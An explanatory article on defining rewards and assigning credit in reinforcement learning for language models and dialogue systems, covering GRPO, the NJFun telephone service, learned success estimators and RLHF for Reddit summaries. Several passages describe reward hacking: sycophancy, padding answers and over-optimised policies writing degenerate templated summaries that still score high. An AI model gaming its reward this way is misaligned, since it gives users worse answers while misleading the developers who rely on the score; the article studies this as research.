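# Defining rewards for language tasks and assigning credit in long conversations

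## What a reward is and why conversations make it hard to define

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts. A rule called the reward function assigns a number, the reward, to the result of each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that it behaves more often in the ways that scored well. Researchers developed the method on board games, robots and similar problems, where the score is often obvious. A game of chess, for example, ends in a win, a draw or a loss.

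Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and helps turn the predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. It used to be a small final stage. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture by Lambert (2026), reproduces estimates by the firm SemiAnalysis that this later training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. One recent model, Beam, went through more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

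Each of those attempts needs a score. If the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compute the score. If the task is to comfort someone or help a customer choose a camera, there is no answer key, so somebody has to define what the score should measure. Conversations add a problem of timing, because the result that matters may appear many messages after the reply that caused it, or after the user has gone. A developer can solve either problem and still have the other. Rewarding completed sales gives the developer a clear definition, but the reward comes only at the end. Having a judge score every reply removes the delay, but the scores may measure the wrong thing.

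### From a number to a change in the model

The policy is the model being trained. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next reply. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a rollout is one complete conversation generated during training.

Suppose a rollout of three turns ends well and earns a reward of 1 at the end, with nothing for the first two replies. The return at a given turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, so here it is 1 at every turn. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

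$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three returns become 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Discounting gives the first reply the least credit because it came first, regardless of how much it contributed to the reward.

A return is also hard to interpret on its own, because success is weak evidence that a reply was good when the conversation would probably have succeeded anyway. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a reply does than expected at that point in the conversation. If 60% of conversations that reach this point succeed, and 75% of those that continue with this reply succeed, the reply has an advantage of 0.15.

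Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, reduces a whole family of training methods, the policy-gradient methods, to one line. With the advantage as the score, it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training makes to them. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (the conversation so far), $a_t$ is what the model did next, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to that action. The expression beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more probable. $A_t$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat the action and a negative one makes it less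 likely, and the larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change to the weights.

$A_t$ is the only term in this formula that represents how good or bad the model's behavior was. The other terms serve to make that behavior more or less likely, so an error in the score directly affects the weights.

The common methods differ mainly in how they obtain the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the return from the text so far, and limits how much each batch of rollouts can change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of several answers the policy gives to the same prompt. This saves substantial memory and computation, because a critic is typically about as large as the policy. Direct Preference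 Optimization (DPO) uses no explicit reward score and instead trains the policy on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Most of these methods also penalise the policy for drifting too far from the starting model.

### What to score

A request for a letter of condolence has many good responses, with hardly a sentence in common. A reward function that measured similarity to one approved letter would give nearly all of them low scores. The reward therefore has to depend on qualities such as tact, which people recognise in a letter far more easily than they can state as a rule.

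Quality also depends on what the user wants. "Make this shorter" may come from a student fifty words over a limit or from a manager who wants three lines for a slide. The user knows which, but the model and anyone who rates the exchange later have to guess. Researchers study this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function but only the person knows the goal it depends on. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the idea to language models. Its reward is a gain that depends on the user's hidden intent and arrives only when the interaction ends, minus a penalty for the effort the assistant requires of the user, such as reading and answering its questions.

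Rating one reply at a time cannot capture that trade. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that training for highly rated single replies discourages a model from asking clarifying questions. This seems plausible, because a clarifying question leaves the request unanswered when it is rated and helps only a turn or two later.

An experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues shows that a hidden goal can make training fail even when rewards come promptly. An assistant helps a simulated player build a house in a Minecraft-like world, but only the player can see the plan. The assistant immediately earns +1 for each block it correctly places or removes and −1 for each mistake. An assistant trained with PPO built almost none of the house, and the player needed 203 actions with its help and 200 alone. The researchers think that an assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most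 blocks wrong at first, so it mainly learns early on to build little or nothing. Their best-tuned version of PPO built 7% of the house. Their own method, which predicts the player's actions and the rewards and uses those predictions to plan ahead, built 27% and cut the player's actions to 158. Building with blocks is very different from conversation, but a chatbot that has learned to give safe, vague answers to people whose aims it can't see would be in a similar position.

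Nobody can measure the real aim directly, so developers train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual sources of these scores and finds a gap in each. A reward model, which learns from human judgments to score text in people's place, reduces many people's differing preferences to one number. A language model used as a judge has its own biases and overlooks some things. Even an automatic check of a mathematics answer ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores the same as a valid proof that reaches the same result.

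Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what the designers wanted from it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues open *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) with a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items and ignored the course. The failure is harder to spot in language models. According to Wang and colleagues, it rarely looks like a breakdown, because the model learns to produce text that looks good to whoever or whatever is scoring it. For instance, answers grow longer than the question needs or agree with whatever the user already believes (sycophancy). Early in training, the proxy and real quality tend to rise together. Later, the proxy may keep rising while quality falls, and a developer who watches only the proxy will miss the decline.

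Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show that it is not obvious how good a proxy must be to rule this out. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A robot rewarded only for the attic scores 1 for cleaning it and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur. This second proxy still omits the kitchen, but they call it unhackable because raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward.

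Such proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a program can mix its behaviours with any probabilities, a proxy that distinguishes between behaviours at all is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, unless the true reward is itself indifferent to everything. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and corrects a more hopeful one from the same work. The corrected version says that if the program has only a finite list of behaviours, and these meet a technical condition, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between behaviours without being a copy of the true reward. Language models are closer to the first case, because they choose each word by probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since a proxy fails if it misorders any two behaviours,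 even ones that training would never reach. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a rising score, but it doesn't establish how often a given proxy will fail in practice.

### Four conversations with one score each

A conversation has two levels, replies and the tokens that make them up. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each token a language model writes is a separate choice. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a reply with probability 0.36. While the model is writing a reply, the text changes only by the tokens it adds. After the reply, the user may answer, misunderstand, change the subject or leave, for reasons the model cannot observe.

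Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each part of a conversation contributed to its outcome, and it has the same two levels. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject, Zhang (2026) separates the question of which turn was critical from the question of which tokens mattered within it. The simplest arrangement is an outcome reward, which gives one score to the whole conversation and so doesn't show which turn or tokens mattered. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, starts from a set-up in which only the last token of the entire interaction receives a reward and every earlier token receives zero. A turn-level reward instead scores each reply separately.

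An invented example shows what GRPO does with outcome rewards. A user's laptop will not charge because its cable is broken. The policy has this conversation four times with a simulated user. Each conversation gets a reward of 1 if the laptop is charging at the end and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks whether the charging light comes on | Declares, wrongly, that the battery is dead | User objects that the battery is new; suggests another cable | 1 | +1 |
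| B | Asks whether the charging light comes on | Suggests another wall socket | Sends the user to a repair shop | 0 | −1 |
| C | Sends the user to a repair shop | Repeats the advice | Repeats the advice | 0 | −1 |
| D | Asks whether the charging light comes on | Suggests another wall socket | Suggests another cable | 1 | +1 |

The rule in *DeepSeekMath* is to take each reward, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

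$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends slightly on how the standard deviation is computed. The other common convention divides by three instead of four under the square root, which gives advantages of about ±0.87 with the same signs. If all four conversations had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from them.

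Every token the policy wrote in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. In rollout A, this includes the false statement about the battery. Most users would have bought a battery, and this conversation succeeded only because the user argued. Training still makes the policy more likely to repeat the false statement. The sensible suggestion to try another socket receives +1 in D and −1 in B, so the two updates roughly cancel. After training on these four rollouts, the policy is more likely than before to give the worse of the two second replies.

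The reward function correctly recorded which laptops were charging. The error comes from applying that one number to three replies of very different quality. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same limitation in models that use software tools, where GRPO can rank a successful rollout above a failed one but cannot separate the useful steps from the redundant or harmful ones within a rollout.

Some of these errors correct themselves with more data. In the example, training already pushed the first reply in the right direction overall, towards asking about the light and away from suggesting the repair shop. Over many groups, the battery reply will appear mostly in failures, and its average advantage will become negative, provided the policy keeps trying both options. The problem with a single late score is therefore mainly noise, which developers can average out by collecting more conversations. The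 number they need depends on how much the reply affects the outcome.

### What a late score costs

Suppose that one reply, swapped for another, raises the chance that a conversation succeeds from 50% to 55%. How many conversations would it take to notice? Medical researchers face the same question when they plan a trial, and Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard approximation for the number $n$ needed in each of two groups:

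$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The two $z$ values depend on how sure the researcher wants to be. By convention they are 1.960, which allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 50% against 55%, the top of the fraction is about 3.91 and the bottom is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. The researcher therefore needs about 1,565 conversations with each version of the reply, or more than 3,100 in all. For 50% against 70%, the researcher needs about 93 with each version.

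Scoring a conversation only at the end often makes the measured effect of a reply much smaller. In the charging-light example, suppose that asking about the light raises the chance that the assistant correctly understands the fault from 50% to 70%. Later replies can still go wrong after the assistant has understood, and some users will find the answer even if it hasn't, so suppose that 62.5% of conversations succeed when it has understood and 37.5% when it has not. Without the question, the assistant understands the fault in half the conversations, and 50% succeed. With the question, the success rate is 0.7 × 62.5% + 0.3 × 37.5%, or 55%. The question is equally useful however it is measured, but detecting its effect takes fewer than 200 conversations in total if understanding is checked right after the reply, and about seventeen times as many if success is checked at the end.

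But someone would have to measure understanding right after the reply, and that measure would be a proxy. A model might learn to restate the problem confidently, which looks like understanding but doesn't fix the laptop. A developer who uses an earlier score to avoid the delay tends to face the problem of defining the reward again.

Experiments with real users need a larger sample, because many users never report how things turned out. If half the outcomes are missing, the correction given by Hickey and colleagues doubles the sample, to about 3,130 for each version of the reply. This correction holds only if outcomes are missing at random. People who leave a conversation because they are annoyed are not a random selection, and collecting more conversations does not remove the resulting bias. Delayed outcomes are also a problem because PPO and GRPO learn from recently generated text. If a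 result arrives two weeks later, training has already changed the model that wrote the reply.

These figures are a guide to how much information an outcome carries, not to how many rollouts training needs. Reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments rather than running a separate trial on every reply, and what it learns from a conversation about a laptop can carry over to one about a phone. But small effects are still hard to detect in training. If a reply's effect is half as large, detecting it takes roughly four times as many conversations.

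### How long the conversations in training have become

When developers first trained chatbots on human preferences, in 2022 and 2023, a typical rollout was a single reply of about 500 tokens. Zhang's survey of 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026 gives the following ranges for tasks that researchers now use. The last four tasks involve agents, which are models that take actions with software and respond to the results.

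| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated shopping and household tasks (WebShop, ALFWorld) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

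In one software-repair experiment, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Plain GRPO assigns one number to all the tokens the agent wrote in such a run, so a wrong step at turn 3 gets the same credit or blame as dozens of correct ones after it. It is safer not to assume a fixed figure for the damage, because the noise also depends on the policy and on how the method computes its baseline. Zhang's survey makes this point, although an earlier passage in it estimates that the signal for each action is roughly a hundred times worse over 100 turns than over one. An experiment called RAGEN provides direct evidence of at least one bad effect. Agents that received a single score per rollout settled into repeating the same safe behaviour.

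Most of these agents work with software, so a developer can sometimes save a copy of a coding environment before turn 3, try two different actions from that point and compare the results. Nobody can return a person to the moment before the third reply. Zhang proves that without such a restart, or strong assumptions in its place, the text and the outcome together may not be enough to tell even whether a reply helped or hurt.

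## A telephone information service rewarded for completed tasks

Around 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs used reinforcement learning to train NJFun, a telephone service, on 311 calls. NJFun helped callers find things to do in New Jersey by searching a database by type of activity, town and time of day. Its speech recogniser made mistakes, so throughout a call the system had to choose how far to rely on the recogniser's output.

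In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) left two kinds of decision to training. The first was how to ask for details. The greeting "How may I help you?" lets a caller give all three details at once, but the answer is harder to recognise because the caller might say almost anything. Asking for the name of a town yields only one detail, but the answer is easier to recognise. The second was whether to check a detail with the caller, which catches errors but makes the call longer. Designers disagreed about both. The researchers wrote every prompt by hand and fixed the obvious steps in advance, so NJFun learned only which of two prepared actions to take.

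NJFun based each choice on a short description of the call, called the state, which had seven features. These recorded whether NJFun had greeted the caller, which detail it was working on, whether it had a value for that detail, how confident the recogniser was (or whether the caller had confirmed the value), how many times it had asked, what kind of answer the recogniser was set to expect, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Only 62 states could occur, and 42 of them offered a choice between two actions, so there were $2^{42}$ possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. During training, NJFun made every choice at random. The researchers had worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense to a caller.

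Each caller had an assigned task, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The reward was zero until the end of the call, when it was +1 if NJFun had searched for exactly the activity, town and time in the task, and −1 otherwise. One caller, whose task was to find historic sites in Stanhope, heard about 11 sites across New Jersey because NJFun searched without a town. That call scored −1, the same as if NJFun had searched for the wrong activity. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) mentions user satisfaction and sales figures as alternative rewards.

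### Passing the final score back through a call

To work out which choices had earned the final score, the researchers estimated a Q-value for each action in each state. This is the total reward to expect after taking the action, provided that the system makes the best available choices from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, which the researchers estimated by counting. If NJFun took an action 40 times in a state and reached a particular next state 30 of those times, the estimate is 0.75. The term with $\max$ is the Q-value of the better action in the next state. The researchers set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so late rewards counted in full. Value iteration then repeatedly recalculates every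 Q-value from those of the possible next states until the values stop changing.

In Singh and colleagues' sample call, NJFun opens with "How may I help you?" and the caller asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser garbles the sentence but identifies the activity, town and time with high confidence. NJFun accepts the activity without checking it, then asks the caller to confirm the town and then the time. It reads out the name of a winery, and the call receives a reward of +1.

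The table works backwards through the four choices in that call. All the counts are invented, as is the value of 0.1 given to the less promising states.

| State | Action in the sample call | What followed in the invented training calls | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time heard with high confidence | Asks the caller to confirm it | 30 calls: 24 scored +1 and 6 scored −1 | 0.6 |
| Town heard with high confidence | Asks the caller to confirm it | 30 calls: 24 reached the state above, 6 reached a state worth 0.1 | 0.5 |
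| Activity heard with high confidence | Moves on without asking | 40 calls: 30 reached the state above, 10 reached states worth 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Start of the call | Gives the open greeting | 160 calls: 80 reached the state above, 80 reached states worth 0.1 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the Q-value is (24 − 6) / 30, or 0.6. Suppose that NJFun skipped the question about the time in another 30 calls, of which 18 succeeded and 12 failed. Skipping then has a Q-value of 0.2, so confirming is better and the state is worth 0.6. The second row uses that figure: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the action in the sample call is also the better one in the remaining states, the same calculation gives 0.4 and then 0.25 for the open greeting. (NJFun actually logged the reward in a closing state that all calls share. The table attaches it to the last choice, because an average over the closing state would mix every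 successful call with every failed one.)

This method divides credit more finely than giving the whole call one score, because the $\max$ term keeps poor later choices from lowering the value of earlier ones. NJFun was choosing at random, so a poor choice often followed a good greeting, but the greeting's Q-value is calculated from the value of the better choice.

The method depends on the state containing everything that matters, but NJFun's states omitted some of it. If the recogniser had recognised "wine tasting" with high confidence, the next state was the same whether or not the caller had confirmed it. If the activity was wrong, the call would fail at the end, and the failure would lower the estimated value of whatever NJFun had done about the town and the time. To check whether the estimates were still useful, the researchers generated 1,000 random policies and compared each one's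 estimated value with the average reward in the training calls that happened to follow it. The correlation was 0.31. It rose to 0.5 among the 369 policies with more than ten matching calls, for which the averages were less noisy. The estimates were therefore rough, but they gave some indication of how a policy would perform.

### Results with new callers

The researchers recruited AT&T employees who had no connection with the project. In training, 54 of them were given six tasks each and made 311 calls in total, as a few did not attempt every task. Under the resulting policy, the system began with the open greeting and switched to narrower questions when it had to ask again. It confirmed details mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low, although the threshold varied with the detail and with how the call had gone. Another 21 employees then tested this fixed policy in 124 calls.

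The share of calls that completed the task exactly rose from 52% to 64%. The p-value was 0.059, so a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two systems were equally good, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is stronger on a more lenient measure, weak completion, which scores a call −1 if any detail is wrong and otherwise gives one point for each correct detail. The Stanhope call scores 2 on this measure. The average score rose from 1.72 to 2.18 (p = 0.029), although NJFun had not trained on this measure.

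Callers' own ratings did not improve. On a scale from −1 for "bad" to 1 for "good", the average fell from 0.18 to 0.11, and willingness to use NJFun regularly fell from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Neither change was statistically significant, and with only 21 test callers, a modest change in either direction could have gone undetected. Test callers also gave fewer very good and very bad ratings than training callers, which the researchers could not explain.

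The change in completion also differed between early and later tasks. On the last four tasks, when callers had some practice, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy had become slightly specialised for experienced callers, who supplied about two thirds of the training calls. Averaging the reward over all calls gives more weight to the group that makes more of them, so a service whose callers mostly phone once might need different training calls.

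The learned policy also did less well with new callers than estimated from the training data. Its estimated average reward was 0.534, equivalent to completing 77% of calls, but it completed 64%. Some shortfall is likely whenever a method picks the highest of many noisy estimates, because the highest estimate tends to be too high by chance.

### Why the late reward was enough

NJFun's calls were short, with 3 to 11 user utterances in training. It had a choice in 42 states, with two actions in each, so there were only 84 Q-values to estimate for those choices. Most of these states also recurred often, and only eight had fewer than ten visits. Every call began in the same state, where NJFun gave the open greeting 156 times and the narrower one 155 times.

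Even so, the data could support only coarse conclusions. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a simple comparison of outcomes with about 155 calls per greeting can detect a difference of roughly 16 percentage points in completion rate. Value iteration uses the same calls more efficiently because it pools all the calls that passed through a given state, but pooling helps little when a state has fewer than ten visits.

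These conditions don't hold for free text. Before building NJFun, Singh, Kearns and colleagues considered using the entire conversation so far as the state, but *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* rejects this as impractical because the number of possible states is unlimited. Almost every conversation would soon reach a state that no other conversation had visited, so there would be no earlier outcomes to count. There are also far more possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible replies of 20 tokens, compared with two in NJFun. A language model therefore needs some way to generalise from one text to another, such as a critic.

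### When nobody has assigned the goal

The experimenters had told each caller what to look for, so they could compute NJFun's reward by comparing the assigned task with the search in the log. When people call for their own reasons, the log still contains the search, but only the caller knows whether it matched what they wanted.

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, studied this problem with a telephone service covering about 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. Each call received a reward of 20 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, minus 1 for every turn, so a six-turn call scored 14 or −6. Calculating the reward required knowing whether the call had succeeded, which was difficult to determine.

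Assigned tasks were an unreliable guide to success even in the laboratory, because in the researchers' experience paid callers departed from them at least 20% of the time. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a caller who was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller asked only for the phone number, got it and reported success, but the check against the task counted the call as a failure. Callers' reports were also unreliable, because some callers forgot part of the task and others worried that their answers would affect their pay. Real customers often hang up once they have what they need, or give a favourable answer out of politeness. Researchers had coped by training only on calls where the task check and the caller agreed, which meant collecting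 about 850 calls to obtain 500.

The 2015 study replaced both measures with an estimate. Su and colleagues generated up to 18,000 calls with simulated users, whose goals the computer had set. They used these calls to train a neural network that processes a call turn by turn and predicts whether it succeeded. The simulated users stated all their requirements, so the network could learn to recognise calls in which the system had supplied everything the user asked for. It could then score calls from people without being given their goals. Policies trained on its scores satisfied paid callers in 89.5% of test calls, against 84.9% for policies trained with the agreement check. The gap is small relative to the uncertainty in the two figures, but the network matched the older method without being given the callers' tasks.

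Its definition of success was narrower than a caller's might be. If a caller asked for a cheap restaurant, got one and then found it unsuitable, the call would still count as a success. The network also worked from the system's interpretation of the caller's words, so it would probably have difficulty detecting an error that the caller never corrected.

Simulated callers differ from real ones, and Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, also tested an estimator that learned from people during training. A neural network condensed each call into 64 numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimated the probability that the call had succeeded by comparing it with earlier calls that callers had rated, allowing for errors in the ratings. After an initial period, the system asked for a rating only when the estimate fell between 15%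 and 85%, and otherwise trained on its own prediction. It asked for about 150 ratings over 850 calls. In the later part of training, callers reported success in 90.9% of calls, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every caller and treated every answer as correct.

The estimator was much better at recognising success than failure. Of the 2,096 calls for which the system relied on the estimate, callers rated 204 as failures. The estimator identified 52% of these, so it rewarded about 98 failed calls as successes, but it almost never classed a successful call as a failure. Su and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the shortage of failed calls to learn from as the policy improved. Differences between simulated and real callers may also have contributed. Simulated users tended to persist until a failing call reached its 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up early, and a short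 abandoned call can look much like a short successful one.

The same division between tests with assigned goals and real use applies to language-model agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores customer-service agents by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state, while a language model plays the customer. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), each of the benchmark's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks was designed to have a single correct outcome. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) still uses this check of the final database and acknowledges that it ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

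Services with real customers have to infer success from weaker signs. *Autonomous Resolution*, a definition published by the customer-service software company Intercom, separates "hard" resolutions from "soft" ones. A hard resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved. The software records a soft resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help, which can also happen when the customer has given up. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) instead has a language model read the conversation and score goal achievement from −1 to 1. The model's instructions give the most weight to the latest exchange, because the user's goal may have changed since the first message.

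Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, consider such judges unreliable and train a model on a service's past conversations to predict where a conversation should end. If the model adds further requests and replies to a conversation that has ended, they take the user's goal to be incomplete. The method needs no record of users' goals, but it assumes that most past conversations succeeded. Soroka and colleagues argue that developers would notice frequent failures by inspecting conversations. If developers missed them, the model would learn to treat an abandoned conversation as a normal ending.

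## Summaries scored by a model of human preference

The experimenters could score NJFun's calls because they had told each caller what to look for. A summary of someone's story has no such test, and it is easier to judge than to write rules for. In 2020, OpenAI trained language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, using a reward from a second model that had learned to predict which of two summaries a person would choose. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way of training chatbots. Deciding what to score was difficult, but the timing of the reward caused no trouble because each attempt was a single summary, scored as soon as it was finished.

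### Counting shared words

Earlier researchers often rewarded summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or short runs of words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. BLEU does much the same for translations. Both take very little compute, but neither measures what a sentence means.

Suppose that a tenant complains about a broken fridge, and the reference summary is "The landlord has not repaired the fridge". One common version of ROUGE doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. It gives these scores to two invented summaries:

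| Summary | True? | Words | Shared words | ROUGE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord has repaired the fridge | No | 6 | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| Fridge still broken after a month of asking | Yes | 8 | 1 | 2/15 = 0.13 |

The false summary scores much higher than the true one, because leaving out "not" lowers the score no more than leaving out "the". Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't help either, since the false summary shares four pairs with the reference and the true one shares none.

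In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) measured how often ROUGE agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. It agreed about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the model trained on human feedback. ROUGE was also a poor target for optimization. When the researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, than when they chose with their own reward model.

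### Turning choices into scores

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, more than half of them from a forum about relationships. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors, called labelers, to compare pairs of summaries. They judged which summary more faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who would read only the summary. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. The researchers also did some comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with the labelers, because labelers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers found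 mediocre. The published collection has 64,832 comparisons.

The reward model began as a copy of a model that could already write summaries. The researchers added a final layer that outputs one number, the score $r$, for a post and a summary. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a person will prefer summary A to summary B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

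If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the labeler chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or 69%. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the summary the labeler chose, so it is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error.

The labelers' choices show only which of two summaries is better, so adding 5 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0.

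The larger of the two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with a labeler on 69.7% of pairs written by the imitation model of the same size, compared with 70.8% agreement between two labelers. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time, so it had learned much more than word counts. It still made odd mistakes. When a labeler corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" in a summary about a smashed phone, the score fell by 0.64. By the formula above, the model predicted that only 35% of people would prefer the correction.

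### A penalty for drifting

The policy started as the imitation model. During training it wrote a summary $y$ of a post $x$ and received this reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The current policy assigns the summary probability $\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$, and the starting model assigned it $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$. The coefficient $\beta$, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is now 20 times more likely to write this summary than the starting model was, the logarithm is 3.0 and the penalty is 0.15. If it is a million times more likely, the penalty is 0.69.

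The average of the logarithm over the summaries that the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of summary. It also keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right.

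Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on a million attempts, then asked labelers to compare its summaries with the Reddit users' own. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, partly because its summaries were longer. OpenAI explains that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write as much as the limit allowed. Correcting statistically for length lowered the figure to 65%, so most of the improvement remained. The policies also wrote good summaries of news articles, on which they had received no feedback.

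To test how much a policy could be optimised against this reward, the researchers trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier reward model. With a little optimisation, labelers liked the summaries more. As the policies moved further from the starting model, labelers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

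A 28-year-old man posted about wanting to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised policy began its summary of the post with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended it with an obscene demand for change. The policy used almost the same template for posts about a landlord who hadn't fixed a fridge and a replacement at work who watched Netflix all day. Each summary still gives a rough idea of the post, and the repeated phrases presumably earned high scores. Labelers hadn't compared summaries like these with normal ones, because the models that supplied the training pairs didn't write that way.

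### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracing such a decline accurately takes a great many human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

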